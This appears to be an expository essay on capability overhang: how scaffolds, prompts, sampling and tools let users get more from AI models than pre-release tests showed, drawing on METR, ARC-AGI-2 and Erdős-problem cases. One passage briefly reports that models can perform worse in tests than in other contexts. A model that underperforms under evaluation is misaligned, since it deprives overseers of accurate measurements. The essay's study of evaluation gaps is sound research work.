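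Jones and colleagues found a way to narrow this uncertainty. They estimate the probability that each request produces a certain behaviour, rather than recording only whether it does. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in the test set to a larger number of requests. In experiments on rare harmful answers, they used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The method is useful for tasks that testers have already thought of, if users' requests resemble the test requests, but it can't find tasks that testers haven't thought of.

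Bounding everything unseen at once takes much more testing than bounding one named task. Thirty failures are enough to bring the upper bound for dividing bills down to about 10%. Li and colleagues asked how many sessions a tester needs to be 95% confident, as before, that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session is below 10%. They used records of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified failures and sorted them into 538 kinds. Only about a fifth of the sessions were candidates for containing a failure, so the chance of meeting a new kind was never much above 20%. Testers still needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this chance had fallen below 10%.

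That number depends on how finely the failures are sorted, and broader categories could lower it. The study also concerns failures rather than capabilities, although counting the kinds not yet seen is the same problem for both. Li and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the chance of meeting something new shrinks towards zero as testers sample more real use, but testers who sample only the uses they intend have no such guarantee.

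### Counting combinations of tools

With four tools, the expenses agent has six possible pairs of tools and four possible sets of three. A tester could try them all. If the company adds a calendar, a travel-booking service, a currency converter and other tools until there are 20, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. If the order matters, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 sequences of five different tools. At €0.10 per run, trying each sequence once would cost about €186,000 for one task and one prompt. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, one way evaluation can fail is by testing components separately when the important behaviour comes from combining them.

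These counts overstate the problem. Most sequences are pointless, because hardly anyone needs to convert a currency, book a room, search the mailbox, open a calendar and send a message in that order. Many others differ only in the order of steps that are interchangeable. Abilities are also correlated. An agent that searches mailboxes and handles spreadsheets well can usually copy a figure from one to the other, so a tester can reasonably infer that ability without testing it.

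If only one sequence in 10,000 did something useful that a tester wouldn't expect from its parts, there would still be 186 such sequences. Testers who picked 300 sequences at random would have about a 3% chance of including any of them. Testers choose more sensibly than that, but so do users, who start with a task and add whatever tools seem to help.

The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and nobody knows the real proportion. It could be so low that combinations add almost nothing to the overhang. But the counts are too high for testers to try every combination, so they need to infer most of what an agent can do from a small number of tests.

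### What tests of general skill can bound

If abilities are correlated, it makes sense to test skills that many tasks require, such as arithmetic, reading and following a long plan. Some direct evidence supports this, though it is old and modest. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) describes a small experiment on sentiment models, which classify texts as positive or negative. Scores on tests of eight specific capabilities helped predict the models' accuracy on texts from new domains. But in some cases, models that were better at one capability did worse in a new domain. An agent with 20 tools does far more varied work than a sentiment model, so the correlation could be weaker or stronger for agents.

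A test of general skill best predicts performance on other tasks from the same pool. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* explains that an agent that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of other questions from the same pool. Real tasks don't come from that pool, so applying the 60% figure to them requires judging how similar they are to the test questions.

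Such tests do not set an upper limit on what an agent can do, because adding other software can improve its results. Suppose that comparing invoices with contracts takes 50 steps, and that tests have shown the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all 50 right in only about 8% of attempts, which seems too unreliable to use. If an employee then adds a program that detects every wrong step and makes the agent retry it once, the chance of getting each step right rises to 99.75%, and the agent gets all 50 right in about 88% of attempts. The testers measured the 95% correctly, but the 8% calculated from it applies only when the agent works without a checking program.

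Few real checking programs catch every mistake, so the gain will usually be smaller. Users can also compensate for a missing skill, for instance by putting worked examples in the prompt. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* concludes that a model that narrowly fails every component of a task could still complete it this way.

Access restrictions are stronger evidence of what an agent can't do than skill tests are. If a company successfully blocks its agent from accessing payroll data, no prompt will make the agent look up a colleague's salary. Low scores on general skills can justify predicting that an agent will do badly at a new task, but the prediction becomes less reliable as users gain more freedom to change the setup.

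### The gap between tests and real use

Bengio and colleagues conclude that tests before release often fail to predict how AI systems behave in real use, a problem they call the evaluation gap. They attribute it partly to poor benchmarks, which may not measure the ability they are meant to measure, and partly to the variety of uses, which makes it very difficult to design tests for every way a system might fail. They say tests of agents have similar limitations.

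Two of the cited studies show that benchmarks can miss unreliable behavior. In one, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In the other, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting.

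Both studies found that systems did worse in use than their test scores suggested. This is good evidence that tests predict real use poorly, but only indirect evidence of capability overhang, which requires that users can get more from a system than its testers did. Experiments have shown that models can perform worse in tests than in other contexts, which points toward overhang. But Bengio and colleagues give no overall figure for how much more users can get from a model than its tests showed.

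## How much the test setup changes what agents can do

Researchers can measure part of an agent's overhang by keeping the model fixed and changing its setup. If the agent does better, the model could do more than the weaker setup showed. But a good scaffold will usually beat a terrible one by a wide margin, even if no competent tester would have relied on the terrible one. The improvement is therefore evidence of an overhang only to the extent that a careful tester might have stopped at the weaker setup.

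### Early estimates

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) collects results on techniques that improve a model after its initial training and sorts the techniques into five types. Tool enhancements teach a model to use a new tool, such as a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives, for instance by adding a few solved examples. Scaffolding enhancements organise the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it. Solution-choice enhancements generate several answers and pick one. Data enhancements produce better data for further training.

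These techniques are hard to compare because each study used its own benchmark, and five points on one benchmark may be worth more than five on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore asked how much more computing power a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, take a model trained with an amount of computation $C$ and measure its score without the technique. Measure the score again with the technique, and call the new score $p^*$. Then estimate $C'$, the amount of computation that training would need to reach $p^*$ without the technique. The gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

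$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion weights that was trained further to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain on those tests is therefore equivalent to more than 20 times the training computation. This is a minimum, because the comparison doesn't show how much larger than GPT-3 a model without tools would have to be to match Toolformer. Many of the other estimates are minimums for the same reason.

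| Technique | Changes the model's weights? | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | No | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking the model to think step by step | No | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times higher |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | No | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 times higher |
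| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Adds a trained verifier | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 200 times higher |
| Toolformer | Yes | Over 20 on several benchmarks | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT, further training on instructions and human preferences | Yes | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | Unchanged |

Only techniques that don't change the weights can reveal an overhang. These techniques made each run more expensive, so whether users can get the improvement depends on their budget. Techniques that change the weights had a one-time cost, typically less than 1% of the original training cost.

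A compute-equivalent gain of 20 can correspond to a modest change in score. Suppose a benchmark score rises by 3 points whenever training computation grows tenfold. A prompt that adds 6 points then has a compute-equivalent gain of 100. If the score rises by 12 points for each tenfold increase, the same 6 points correspond to a gain of only about 3. InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 probably has more to do with how little a model learns about following instructions from raw text than with a huge increase in ability.

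Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. They stress that each gain applies to a particular benchmark, whereas more training helps with nearly everything. They leave open how much the techniques would achieve together.

In March 2024, METR tested a series of improvements to an agent built on GPT-4, using 195 tasks that included programming puzzles, server repairs, web research and rough numerical estimates. Each attempt was limited to 500,000 tokens. The raw version of GPT-4, trained only to predict text, succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points) in a basic scaffold with only a command line and a way to run Python code. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, succeeded on 30% (±6 points) in the same scaffold.

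METR then put considerable effort into improving the scaffold. It added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images, rewrote the prompts, and finally had GPT-4 propose eight actions at every step. A copy of GPT-4 further trained on 8,947 human ratings picked the best one. These changes raised the success rate by 8 points to 38%, again give or take 6 points, but the increase was not statistically significant. OpenAI's training had added about 26 points, roughly as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 added with the best scaffold.

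Only the 8-point increase bears on overhang, because the other came from OpenAI's training, which produced new weights. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. It also gave reasons why its results might overstate or understate the possible gains. For some kinds of task, it had kept only those on which a GPT-4 Turbo agent had some success, which may exaggerate the differences between agents of that strength. On the other hand, it tried a limited selection of techniques and didn't have full access to the weights.

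GPT-4 did noticeably worse with two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, than with METR's basic one, so a tester could have underrated the model just by choosing a well-known scaffold.

### One model in several scaffolds

Newer models still show large scaffold effects on some tasks. In Starace's comparison of three scaffolds on GAIA questions, a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by 3 to 28 percentage points.

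| Model | Gap on Level 1 | Gap on Level 2 | Gap on Level 2 if interrupted runs count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The last column differs for the Claude models because a software error in the connection to Anthropic's service cut off some of their runs, mostly in the two scaffolds that plan first. Without those runs, Opus 4.7 answered 56% of Level 2 questions correctly in ReAct and 84% in the scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater. Counting the interrupted runs as failures halves that gap, from 28 points to 14. Nobody knows how the interrupted runs would have ended, but if they had done no better than the completed ones, the true gap would be between those two figures.

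Much of that 28-point gap may come from ReAct's different tools, since Opus gained about equally from both of the other scaffolds. The gap is still useful for measuring overhang, because users can change an agent's tools as well as its loop. But the difference in tools makes the gap much weaker evidence that a team of planner, actor and rater works better than a single loop.

The loop's effect is clearer with Haiku. When Haiku had to write a whole plan before using any tools, its accuracy on Level 1 was 23%, well below its accuracy in the other two scaffolds, one of which had exactly the same tools.

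Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode switched off, because pilot runs showed that the cost of reasoning varied unpredictably between companies. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan could make up for some of the missing reasoning, so the gaps might be smaller in ordinary use. The GAIA answers he used are also public, and some models may have memorised a few. Still, his largest gap resembles one he cites from Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

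The models also behaved differently in the three scaffolds. On Level 2 they made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt in ReAct and about 6 in the scaffold that plans everything first. When a tool call failed partway through, they still reached the right answer 38% of the time in ReAct, compared with 57% in the scaffold with a rater. This may be because the rater catches the mistake and sends the work back, but Starace didn't test that.

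*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading open-source scaffolds, all built around GPT-4o, on 300 real problems in software projects and compared which problems each solved, not just how many. The best scaffold solved 147, but 184 were solved by at least one of the five and only 52 by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that the 37 problems the best scaffold missed but another solved were within GPT-4o's reach.

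Their account includes no repeated runs of the same scaffold, which would show how much of this is luck. Suppose the best scaffold always solves 110 problems, solves another 74 half the time, and never solves the rest. A single run would solve about 147, and five runs would together solve about 182, nearly as many as the five different scaffolds did. Luck could account for most of the 37 extra problems. It is a poor explanation for the differences in the totals, though, because the four weaker scaffolds solved between 102 and 119 problems each. A user who ran all five would also have to work out which proposed fix was right.

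The same paper gives an example of a scaffold turning a success into a failure. An agent repaired faulty code and its tests passed. It then recorded the change in the project's history, as a programmer normally would. The scoring program collected only changes not yet recorded there, so it received an empty file and marked the task as failed. According to Hao and colleagues, telling an agent to check for this before submitting can by itself raise its success rate by more than 2%.

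Hao and colleagues later built an agent that reads the records of another agent's runs and rewrites that agent's scaffold. Across 13 groups of tasks, the rewritten scaffolds beat a human-designed one by an average of 8.3 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.7 points with GPT-4o mini. The rewriting agent usually needed only 20 to 30 practice tasks. The researchers have an interest in showing that human designs can be improved, but the result suggests that users may soon be able to improve a scaffold without much engineering skill.

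### Cost, and the fit between model and scaffold

A better scaffold can also make an agent cheaper without making it more accurate. This still increases reachable capability, because the same budget pays for more attempts. A budget of €1,000 covers 100 attempts at €10 each, or 10,000 at €0.10 each.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied costs using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of results for 18 models on several agent benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks have results for the same model with both a scaffold built for that benchmark and a general-purpose one. In the most extreme cases, switching to the specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The price of running models at a fixed level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year, so that saving equals roughly two years of progress. Some other specialised scaffolds improved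 accuracy only by using many more tokens.

The effect also depended on the model. On GAIA, the specialised scaffold made some models cheaper to run and more accurate, but made others worse. But on a scientific programming benchmark, a scaffold that had models debug their own code helped every model.

Changing the scaffold can therefore change which model looks best. On GAIA, a model that beat another in the general-purpose scaffold had only about a 58% chance of also beating it in the specialised one, compared with 50% if the two rankings were unrelated. Rankings were much more stable on some other benchmarks. Starace also cites a study by Ndzomga (2026), covering 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which scores shifted but rankings remained stable.

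Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in scores than models do, after accounting for cost and benchmark. That result depends on which scaffolds and models are on the leaderboard. Adding a few deliberately bad scaffolds would increase the share of variation due to scaffolds, and adding a few very old models would do the same for models. Gundlach and colleagues call their work a first pass and acknowledge that most of their comparisons depend on a single general-purpose scaffold and that the specialised ones may be fitted too closely to their benchmarks.

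A model can do better in one scaffold than another partly because of how it was trained. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested four open models that other developers had trained further for programming, using four scaffolds and 500 software problems. One model, trained on records of agents working in the OpenHands scaffold, solved 49.7% of the problems there and 20.4% in mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code that offers only a command line. Another model solved 52.6% in OpenHands and 8.4% in the OpenCode scaffold. It wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode didn't accept, so most of its runs contained no usable action.

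Thangarajah and colleagues blame the further training, because the original models' scores varied less between scaffolds. The variation was smaller in percentage points, but it is doubtful that it was smaller proportionally. One of the original models fell from 29% to 8%, a loss of nearly three-quarters, whereas the drop from 49.7% to 20.4% is a loss of about three-fifths.

Whatever the cause, a tester who puts every model into the same in-house scaffold could seriously underrate some of them. Thangarajah and colleagues tried asking two models to plan first, but this added only about 2 points, recovering little of the loss. All the models tested were fairly small open models, and the largest commercial models may adapt better to unfamiliar scaffolds.

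### Where a different scaffold made little difference

METR had a practical reason to check this for commercial models, because it estimates their time horizons mostly with two generic scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Triframe is the more elaborate scaffold. It proposes several actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one. Sceptics suspected that models would do much better in Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI have refined for programmers and for their own models.

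In February 2026 METR reported that Claude Code and Codex did not outperform its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and repeated the comparison on many random resamples of its data to see how far the results depended on the particular tasks. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these resamples, essentially a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

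A larger token budget didn't help much either. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 still seemed to be improving as it approached its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The preliminary result barely changed. GPT-4 had likewise stopped improving by 500,000 tokens in the 2024 experiment. These plateaus are specific to the models and tasks tested, and AISI's tests of hacking skills show that much larger budgets can help on other tasks.

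The records of the runs suggest that the commercial scaffolds had no advantage because their makers designed them for a user who checks in on the work, and METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, discovered at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs, it also wasted most of its limited queries because its script didn't print the results.

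This evidence is limited, partly because METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version made for Codex. METR thinks GPT-5-Codex might do better there, though probably not by more than a factor of two, which would still be a sizeable gain. METR also expects that minor changes to Claude Code and Codex could make the agents moderately better.

METR's result is compatible with the large gaps found by Starace and by Gundlach and colleagues, because the studies used different baselines. Starace used an unmodified ReAct scaffold from a public library. METR had preliminary evidence that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and it compared each commercial scaffold with the one that seemed better for that model, which left less room for improvement. The difference in baselines also explains why Gundlach and colleagues could find that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude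 Code on one benchmark, where they compared it with other scaffolds.

This suggests that a tester can close much of the gap with little effort by trying two or three decent scaffolds and reporting the best result, at least for software tasks like METR's. A tester who tries only one can't tell whether the model is like GPT-5.5, which did about equally well in all of Starace's scaffolds, or like Opus 4.7.

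Scaffold effects may also be smaller for some kinds of test. Starace cites Gringras (2026), who ran 62,808 trials of six models on safety benchmarks and found that the scaffold had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same.

Automated scoring can also exaggerate what an agent can do. In August 2025 METR reported that 38% of an agent's software changes passed automated tests, but none of the passing changes it reviewed was good enough to merge into the project. Many of the scaffold comparisons rely on such tests. If a new scaffold raises the pass rate by 10 points, the share of changes that a project would accept could rise by much less, or not at all.

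### Whether the gap is growing

It is harder to say whether the gap is growing, but the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* gives reasons to worry that it is. Most of what people now know GPT-3 can do was unknown when OpenAI released it, and people find more abilities in a model as they study it and build better scaffolds. But companies put most of their effort into the next model, so they never fully explore the current one. If a company has promised to stop when its models reach some dangerous ability, its newest model may already have that ability by the time a test detects it.

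Gabriel Alfour defended the post in the comments, arguing mainly that the overhang exists and that people consistently underestimate it. He thinks it has grown in some respects, because companies are racing, and shrunk in others, because people find the easiest improvements first. He also thinks an hour spent learning to write better prompts still brings large gains, and that more advanced techniques should bring larger ones.

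One critic guessed instead that the gap has stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4. Developers now train models extensively by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success. This should teach a model to use its abilities well, at least on tasks like those in training and with a similar amount of computing per task. Much more computing might give a model the abilities of one released 6 to 12 months later, but the price would make this somewhat impractical.

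The same critic proposed a way to estimate the largest the gap could be on other tasks. Office work is messier than programming, its results are harder to check automatically, and models may perform below their ability on it. A tester can measure how well a model does on the kinds of tasks it was trained for and assume that, with better elicitation, it could do equally well on messy ones. Suppose an agent succeeds at 85% of programming tasks that take a person four hours, but only 40% of office tasks of the same length. The tester would then estimate that the agent could succeed at 85% of the office tasks, which makes the elicitation gap about 45 points.

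This is a sensible way to produce a cautious estimate, but it doesn't give an upper limit. Four hours of programming and four hours of office work may not be equally hard for a model, and the critic conceded that working out how ability transfers between them isn't trivial. The estimate could also miss a narrow skill at which the model is far better than it is in general. The critic mentioned such skills as a possible source of overhang, but had seen little sign of them.

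Others in the discussion thought the gap was probably largest for messy tasks. One pointed to an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop, with poor results. Anthropic attributed many of the mistakes to a lack of scaffolding, such as more careful prompts and easier-to-use business tools. This is plausible but untested until someone adds the scaffolding to see whether the shop does better.

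Another critic asked for a concrete task that current models fail but could do with better elicitation. Alfour replied with a list of techniques, including prompting, scaffolding and further training. He argued that in three years people will know much better how to use today's models, just as they know more now than they did three years ago. History supports him, but he didn't name a task, and a tester can't predict from his argument whether better methods will raise a score by 2 points or by 40.

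The two sides also assume different amounts of time and money. Alfour wants safety tests to allow for what researchers will discover over the next two, five or ten years. His critics are mostly talking about what a skilled person could get out of a model now, at a reasonable price. A model could easily have a small gap by their standard and a large one by his. The longer view makes most sense for models with published weights, because nobody can withdraw the weights when a better technique appears. But some of the later improvement would come from further training, which would not count as overhang.

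The gap may also grow. One commenter suggested that today's elicitation methods would probably fail on sufficiently advanced systems, and that they are more likely to fail gradually than all at once. If so, tests would fall further behind with each new model. The commenter described this as a new argument and didn't hold it strongly. It is hard to assess because today's results wouldn't show a gap that today's methods can't detect.

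The available measurements don't settle the dispute. Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the three Claude models, this was true on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for the weakest model to 3 for the strongest. On the harder questions, the gap stayed above 20 points for all three. Stronger models may therefore need less help with easy work but just as much with hard work. However, all three models belong to one generation, so the comparison provides little evidence about change over time. Gundlach and colleagues state that they have too little data from different dates to tell whether scaffolds are improving.

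METR's 2024 experiment comes closest to a measurement over time, because its four scaffolds roughly followed METR's own progress over the previous year. That year of work raised the score of a fixed version of GPT-4 by 8 points, which is within the range of chance. A commenter under the forum post suggested a better test, asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's models with the best possible elicitation. Where the old weights are still available, testers could run those models in current scaffolds and compare the results with their scores at release. Repeating this for several generations would show whether the gains from later scaffolds are growing or shrinking.

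## How users find capabilities that were not tested

Users find untested capabilities mostly by trying to get their own work done. An accountant, a nurse and a chess coach bring different problems and knowledge to the same model. Users can often tell at once whether an attempt worked, because the code runs or the total matches the bank statement. They keep the prompts and programs that help, and some publish what they found for others to use.

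A test team usually knows more about AI models than these users do, but it has much less time. Suppose ten testers spend eight weeks on a model and each tries 20 new ideas a day, for a total of 8,000 attempts. After release, 100,000 users each try one new idea a month. If one idea in 50,000 reveals a certain capability, the testers have about a 15% chance of finding it, and the users have about an 86% chance in the first month. The users' real chance is lower because they copy each other and have many poor ideas. If only a tenth of their attempts are as useful as a tester's, their chance falls to 18% in the first month but reaches 91% within a year.

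The search works badly where answers are hard to check. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom complains about people who have an AI model write a proof of 100 to 200 pages and then ask the model to check it. No human has read these proofs, and he expects no human will. Users also publish their successes far more often than their failures, so published discoveries are poor evidence of how often the method works.

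A capability that a user reports discovering may not be an overhang. The user may have supplied the ability, the success may have been luck, or the developer may have already known about the capability.

### A prompt that raised arithmetic scores

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave arithmetic problems to text-davinci-002, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and added the sentence "Let's think step by step". The model wrote out its reasoning, and they then used a second prompt to get the final answer. On MultiArith, a set of problems that take several steps, the share of correct answers rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, another set of this kind, it went up from 10.4% to 40.7%. Small models gained little from the added sentence, and it did not help on some other tasks. On one test of common sense, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 68.8%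 to 64.6%.

Five words can't teach a model arithmetic, but they might have helped in some accidental way, for example by making the prompt longer. Kojima and colleagues checked this by trying 16 different phrases on MultiArith, including these:

| Phrase added | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
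| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

All nine phrases that encouraged reasoning scored at least 45.7%, and none of the other seven scored above 18.8%. So the model already had the ability, and the phrase got the model to use it. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference, because the model always produced the most probable next token, and repeating the test should therefore give the same answers. Reporting the best of 16 phrases may have slightly inflated the result.

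It is harder to rule out that OpenAI already knew, because Kojima and colleagues ran most of their tests in April and May 2022 and built on a paper by Wei and colleagues, who had got similar gains by putting worked examples in the prompt. The case for an overhang is stronger for the original GPT-3 of 2020. Gwern, a writer who collected early experiments with that model, dates the discovery to July 2020. In his account, GPT-3 failed at most multiplication problems, as OpenAI's own paper had found. Users of OpenAI's programming interface and of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, then got it to solve such problems by writing a dialogue in which a character worked through the steps. One early experimenter, commenting under the forum post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, recalls struggling to find the right prompts and almost giving up several times.

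These accounts are practitioners' recollections, not measurements. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, a page of his public notes, Matuschak counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the paper on step-by-step prompting. He suggests from this same episode that reliable tests of a model's capabilities before release may be impossible, but one case is too little evidence for that. If Gwern's date is right, users found the technique within about two months, so most of the 19 months fell between their discovery and researchers' measurement of it.

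Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning into their models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) explains that modern models reason in steps without a special prompt because their training data is full of worked solutions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes developers training models further for this purpose. Adding the old instruction to a reasoning model can now do harm, and *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes a significant drop in performance on various cognitive psychology tasks. A tester today can get step-by-step reasoning by asking a plain question, while users in 2020 had to discover the prompt for it. But the training also changed the weights, so some of the improvement since then is new ability rather than old ability that users had missed.

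### A scaffold built by one outsider

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver gets two guesses at applying the rule to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a scaffold for these puzzles that Land built as an independent researcher over several months in late 2025. He used existing models from three companies without further training.

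Land's scaffold collects up to 29 candidate answers to a puzzle, 21 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, seven from Google's Gemini 3 Preview and one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In some attempts the model receives the puzzle as text, in others it receives a picture, and in others it has to write a program that turns one grid into the next. If the early candidates agree, the scaffold stops there to save money. Then three more runs of GPT-5.2 judge the candidates. Each run reads the reasoning behind all the candidates and nominates two answers, and the scaffold submits the two with the most points.

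In February 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, announced the scaffold's score on 120 puzzles that it keeps private. The other rows show results on the same puzzles at that time.

| System | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | 2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | 1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | 15.72 |
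| Gemini 3 Pro in a scaffold by Poetiq | 54.0% | 30.57 |
| Land's scaffold | 72.9% | 38.99 |
| Panel of people | 100% | 17.00 |

Land's scaffold, which mainly uses GPT-5.2, scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 alone and cost about 20 times as much to run. This shows no overhang for someone who can spend only 2 dollars on each puzzle, but a large one for someone who can spend 40, if testers had seen no score higher than GPT-5.2's without the scaffold.

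Most of the gain seems to come from making many varied attempts. In a run that Land analysed on the published puzzles, his scaffold got 128 of the 167 grids right. Taking the two most common answers, without any judges, would have got about 120. The judges did pick out some correct answers that voting would have missed, including one on a puzzle where 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer, eight agreed on another, and only one was right. Land did not rerun the system with each part removed, because a full run costs about 2,400 dollars, so it is unclear how well 29 plain attempts by GPT-5.2 would have done.

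Some of Land's findings would have been hard to predict. He tried nine ways of writing a grid as text and found that a poor choice lowered performance by around 10%. Slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones, possibly because exact pictures led the models to read the cells one at a time instead of looking at the shapes. Detailed instructions on how to reason made the results worse. A test team would have had to spend months on one kind of puzzle to find all this.

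In his basic prompt, Land tells the model to work out the rule from the examples, and he never saw the unpublished puzzles, so the answers did not come from him. Chance could move a score on 120 puzzles by about 8 points either way, much less than the gain. The scaffold scored 76.1% on the published puzzles, which he had used to tune it, and 72.9% on the unpublished ones. The small drop suggests that the tuning carried over. The scaffold also scored 94.5% on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which he had not used to design it.

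Developers already knew that sampling many answers and choosing among them helps, since Davidson and colleagues had collected results on this in 2023. It is not publicly known whether anyone at OpenAI had measured how much this would improve GPT-5.2's results on these puzzles. Because the system used a mixture of models, nobody can attribute the 20 points to one set of weights. GPT-5.2 produced most of the candidates and did all the judging, so it probably accounts for most of them.

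Land released his code, so other people can reuse months of his work and pay only for the runs. The advantage may not last, because newer models had already narrowed the gap on their own, at a fraction of the cost, by the time he wrote his paper.

### An old conjecture and a single prompt

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems. Bloom runs a website that lists them, and in late 2025 its users began giving the open ones to AI models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several startups were also interested, but at first most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models. Quanta Magazine reports that this surprised Bloom. Then, in May 2026, OpenAI solved one of the best-known problems with an internal model.

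Two of the hobbyists were Liam Price and Kevin Barreto, both in their early twenties. They noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. Price also gave each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until he had something that looked workable. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto announced a solution to problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper.

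In January 2026, users had more success with Erdős problem 728. GPT-5.2 Pro produced an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system made by the startup Harmonic, turned it into a proof that a computer can check. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that nobody could find an earlier solution, even a user with a record of finding them. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the January results as low-hanging fruit, and 728 as a minor problem that was solved with known methods. Problem 397, another of that month's successes, turned out to be a question from a Chinese selection test for the 2012 Mathematical Olympiad.

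Problem 1196 is a better test because experts had tried it and got stuck. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Each number $n$ in the set has the weight $1/(n \log n)$. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured in 1966 that if every number in the set is at least $x$, the weights add up to at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as $x$ grows. The best earlier result, by Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, was an upper bound of about 1.399.

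The new proof uses a random walk. Start at a large number and keep dividing, moving from $n$ to $n/q$ with probability

$$\frac{\Lambda(q)}{\log n}$$

where $\Lambda(q)$ is $\log p$ if $q$ is a power of a prime $p$, and zero otherwise. From 12, for example, the walk goes to 6 with probability 28%, to 3 with probability 28% and to 4 with probability 44%. Every number on the walk divides the one before it, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of visiting each member therefore add up to at most 1. With well-chosen starting points, the chance of visiting $n$ is close to its weight, so the weights can't add up to much more than 1 either.

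Price got this idea from GPT-5.4 Pro with one prompt. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that he did not know the problem's history when he typed it in. The model found the solution in about 80 minutes and wrote it up in another 30, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Nature describes Price as having no formal training in mathematics, while Quanta Magazine reports that he studied some at college before leaving. He doesn't think he knows enough to check the proofs he gets.

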